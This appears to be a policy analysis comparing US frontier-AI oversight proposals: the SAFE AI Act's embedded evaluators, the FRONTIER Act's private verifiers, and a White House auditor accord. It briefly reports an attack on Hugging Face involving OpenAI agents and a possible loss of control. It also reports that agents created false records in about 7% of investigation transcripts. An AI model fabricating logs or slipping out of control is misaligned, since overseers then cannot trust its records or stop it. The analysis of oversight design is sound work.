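Ball and Ramakrishnan make a much stronger case about which developers the law should cover than about what it should require of them. They accept this, writing that their proposal is compatible with anything from light to strict requirements, including some that concern individual models. Congress could choose which developers to cover based on their spending and still make each of them wait for approval before releasing a model.

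ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for both an audit of the company's general practices and an assurance that specific systems are safe. It also says the government should keep the authority to act, even if private firms eventually do most of the checking. Without that authority, an examiner who found a serious problem a week before launch could only report it.

The fight over Anthropic's proposals shows how much this matters to advocates of regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) said the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. After other safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked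 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment. Each model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

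The draft would therefore cover models that the public may never see. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. Placing a team of ten officials in each of six AI companies would cost about $27 million a year, the same as the six shared teams in the queueing example.

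The harder problem is deciding when internal deployment begins. Developers make many checkpoints, and staff may try several of them. If a developer gave its programmers three candidates for each flagship and the law required testing each one, evaluators would have three times as many models to test. They could test only the first and retest after large changes, but it would again be hard to decide which changes are large.

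Most of the draft's measures would also start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the 2026 pace, the four leading developers would release about 31 flagship models in those 18 months.

The sponsors describe the emergency power more narrowly than the power to block. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the emergency power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that worried the evaluators but didn't pose that level of danger might therefore go ahead during those 18 months.

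### Private verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Like the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act would have private independent verification organizations do the checking instead of government evaluators. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the first version in July, and Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored it. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would set no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. It would also leave stronger state laws in place.

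The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the verifiers' work in more detail, though some of this may have changed. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier, which would assess the company continuously and could see its unredacted records at any time. A large developer below those thresholds would need only an annual audit. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) points out that this audit would check whether the developer complied with a framework it had chosen, not whether the framework was good enough.

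Verifiers in the July version couldn't block anything themselves. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

These powers would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It began on July 11 and was winding down by the next day, so it could have ended before a verifier completed the referral. Only OpenAI's own monitoring could have worked fast enough. A verifier could have helped before the attack by checking whether that monitoring existed and whether anyone could shut the agents down.

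The incident might not have justified an order afterwards either. Under the July bill, a catastrophic risk had to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control, but to issue an order, the Secretary would have needed evidence that something much worse could follow.

The July bill also left a gap by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Anthropic could therefore have been subject to continuous assessment while many of its models were exempt from emergency orders. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. If the revised bill keeps this definition, it will have the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified, even though it supervises companies.

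Supporters say private verifiers could adapt faster than the law. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy group Fathom, called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real results. But ARI says this market doesn't exist yet, so it wants the government to do the checking at first and hand the work over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

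### The auditors due by December 31

The third arrangement is already under way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are parties to a September 29 accord with the White House that includes external safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". On December 3, company executives and the leaders of the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals.

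By December 31, each company is supposed to set up an internal safety team and hire its auditors. By January 31, it should have standards for its internal controls and an independent committee to review whether it is keeping its promises, according to the Chinese news site IT Home. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January dates.

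The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they need. The companies have promised to monitor "critical areas", but IT Home reports that no one has fully defined them. An auditor hired in December could start by learning how the company works, but couldn't yet judge whether its controls were good enough.

Finding auditors everyone trusts may also be difficult. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk. An accounting firm wouldn't face that criticism, but it would have to learn how to test a frontier model.

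The table compares the three designs. Entries for the FRONTIER Act combine what is known of the revised version with details from July.

| Design | What someone would check | When | Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Each model, against government standards | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block it |
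| Revised FRONTIER Act | The largest developers' safety practices and controls | Continuously, in the July version | Licensed private verifiers | The government can block dangerous models; in July, only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| September 29 accord | Internal controls in areas still to be defined | After the companies hire auditors, due by December 31 | External auditors and an independent committee | None reported |

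Of these proposals, only the SAFE draft clearly combines a test of each model with a power to stop it, both inside the company and at release. The MONITOR Act would go further at release by requiring approval.

### Would reviewers who already know the model be faster?

Evaluators inside a company could save time on each review. They would already have secure access and know the developer's tests, and could try early checkpoints during training. CAISI and UK AISI have sometimes had a week or less to do all of this.

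The investigation at OpenAI is decent evidence that returning to a company helps. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts after they raised questions about the data in their first report and pointed out gaps in their second. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR later set out what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. A permanent team could arrange much of that access before anything went wrong.

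A supervisor with access to the evidence would still have to go through it. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they said the agents were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI on this one incident, more than a ten-person review team would get for computing in a year under the Institute for Progress' 8% allowance. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created, so a supervisor can't assume the logs are accurate.

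Access also wouldn't shorten the slowest tests, such as laboratory trials, and evaluators would still need to test the final checkpoint even if they knew the earlier ones well.

Permanent teams could make developers wait longer. In the earlier queueing example, giving each of the four teams its own developer raised the average wait from 27 days to about 138. A permanent team would have to cut its average review from 30 days to about 20 to bring the wait down to 24 days, and to 15 to bring it down to about ten days.

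The formula probably overstates the problem because it assumes that each developer's models arrive at random. OpenAI chooses its launch dates and would rarely submit two flagship models in the same week if it knew only one team could review them. A shared group of specialists could also help with the final tests while the permanent team prepared for the next model, although each specialist would then see several competitors' secrets.
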